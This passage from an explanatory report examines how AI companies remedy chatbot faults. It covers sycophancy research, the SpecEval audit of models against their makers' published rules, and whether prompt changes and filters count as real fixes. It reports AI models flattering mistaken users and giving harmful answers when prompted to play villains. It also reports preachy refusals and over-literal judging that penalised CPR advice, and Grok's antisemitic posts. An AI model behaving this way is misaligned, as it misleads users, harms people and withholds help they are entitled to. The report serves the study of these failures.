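Shapira and colleagues then set a tiny number of weights to zero in open models to reduce sycophancy, and the models again became less receptive to reliable corrections. They conclude that deferring to a mistaken user and learning from new information partly depend on the same mechanisms. If they are right, a company that reports only a fall in sycophancy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, also needs to report how often the model now rejects a user who is right.

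*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the size of this trade-off varies with how much the model may write before it answers, and that a model with room to reason can correct itself when a user objects without explaining why. Multiple-choice tests that require an immediate answer may therefore make the side effects look worse than they would be in an ordinary chat.

There is less evidence on how long either remedy lasts. An instruction works from the first message but may lose its effect as the conversation gets longer. Trained behaviour does not depend on an instruction, but it may not extend to new kinds of question. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, say that earlier fixes of this sort often weakened after minor changes to a prompt. Their own method, which rewards useful reasoning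 steps as well as the right final answer, reportedly holds up better on unfamiliar questions, though they tested it themselves, on three small models.

### Models against their makers' rulebooks

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google follow their own makers' published rules, as they should if publishing or editing a rulebook were enough to change a chatbot. The researchers divided each company's rules into separate statements, had GPT-4.1 write test prompts, and kept 20 per statement. A model from the same company then judged whether each answer complied.

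| Company | Statements | Test prompts | Answers that complied | Answers that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 82% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 76% | 24% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% | 36% |

The researchers deliberately had each company's own model do the judging, although that sounds too generous, because a company has little room to complain about a standard its own model applies. They also averaged the scores of judges from all three companies and got similar results.

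Google scored poorly partly because the researchers could find no better document to test it against than a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot. The rules in that paper were not written for the Gemini models in the test, and they are not the AI Principles that Google cited to the public.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary conversations, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers. The judges also sometimes applied the rules too literally. OpenAI's rules on emergencies tell a model to give only generic advice and to admit that it lacks training. The judges therefore marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which someone in an emergency might need.

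Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules better overall than OpenAI's own models did, although Anthropic presumably did not train them on those rules. Companies want many of the same things from a chatbot, so a model can score well on rules it wasn't trained on. This makes it especially hard to credit the documents for the models' good behavior.

OpenAI's document does seem to have affected model behavior on narrower points. Under its rules, refusals should be about one sentence long, without preaching. GPT-4.1 complied, while Claude and Gemini models tended to lecture. A specific rule about style is easy to grade in training.

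The audit can't show what happens when a company edits its rules, as Meta did in August 2025. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the old passages and once without them, and compare the results. The audit does show that a lot can go wrong between writing a rule and getting a model to follow it, even at companies that publish their rules and say they train on them.

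### Whether a fix has to change the weights

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what counts as a correction. One view is that the company has fixed the problem if a limit or a filter reliably prevents a harmful reply, because users only deal with the finished product. What the model would have written otherwise is then of interest mainly to researchers. The opposing view is that the company has only covered the problem up, and that it will return when somebody lifts the limit, rewrites the instructions or puts the model into another product.

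Each side could cite *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026). With its weights unchanged, the model tested agreed sycophantically 93 percent of the time under a casually worded prompt, 5 percent under a neutral one and 2 percent under one that addressed it as an expert. A company that used the expert prompt would see little sycophancy, at least on questions like these, but editing the prompt to make the chatbot friendlier could bring it back. This is a realistic worry, given that xAI edited Grok's prompt several times in one week of July 2025.

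Some fixes that work without retraining the model hold up better than a prompt. Lu and colleagues limited how far a model's internal activity could move from its usual character while it wrote. In two open models, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent when prompts assigned the model a dangerous role, with no overall loss on tests of ability. A filter that checks each reply separately should also keep working over a long conversation, although users may find wording it misses.

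The experiments give little support to another assumption behind the case for insisting on new weights, that training removes a tendency. Lu and colleagues tested three models that had all been through post-training. The models gave harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5 percent of dangerous questions, but to between 65 and 89 percent when a prompt told them to play a suitable villain. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its intended character. A retrained model can therefore also return to its old behavior under new instructions.

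The two views are therefore closer than they seem. Any of these remedies can fail when conditions change, but they survive different changes. The next edit to a system prompt can undo a fix made there. A filter survives that edit but isn't included when a company sells the model to outside developers. The effects of new training remain wherever the model is used, which is a great advantage, but any stubbornness the training caused remains too.

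For a single product that a company controls and keeps testing, the first view seems right. Meta protects a teenager better by switching a character off than by retraining it to misbehave one-tenth as often. Switching it off should therefore count as a remedy, even though the model's weights stay the same.

The second view is the better guide when a company offers the same model in many places or treats a restriction as temporary. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the developer interface as on ChatGPT's website, so whatever protected people on the website was missing elsewhere. A company that plans to lift a cap also needs to know what the model will do without it.

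A company that has added a limit, a filter and a new instruction can find out fairly easily which of them fixed a fault. It can remove them one at a time from a private copy of the product and count how often the fault returns. xAI ran a similar test in July 2025, when it removed lines from Grok's prompt to find the cause of the antisemitic posts. Repeating the test on the repaired chatbot, with hostile threads and differently worded instructions, would have shown how much the repair depended on keeping the three deleted lines out of the prompt.
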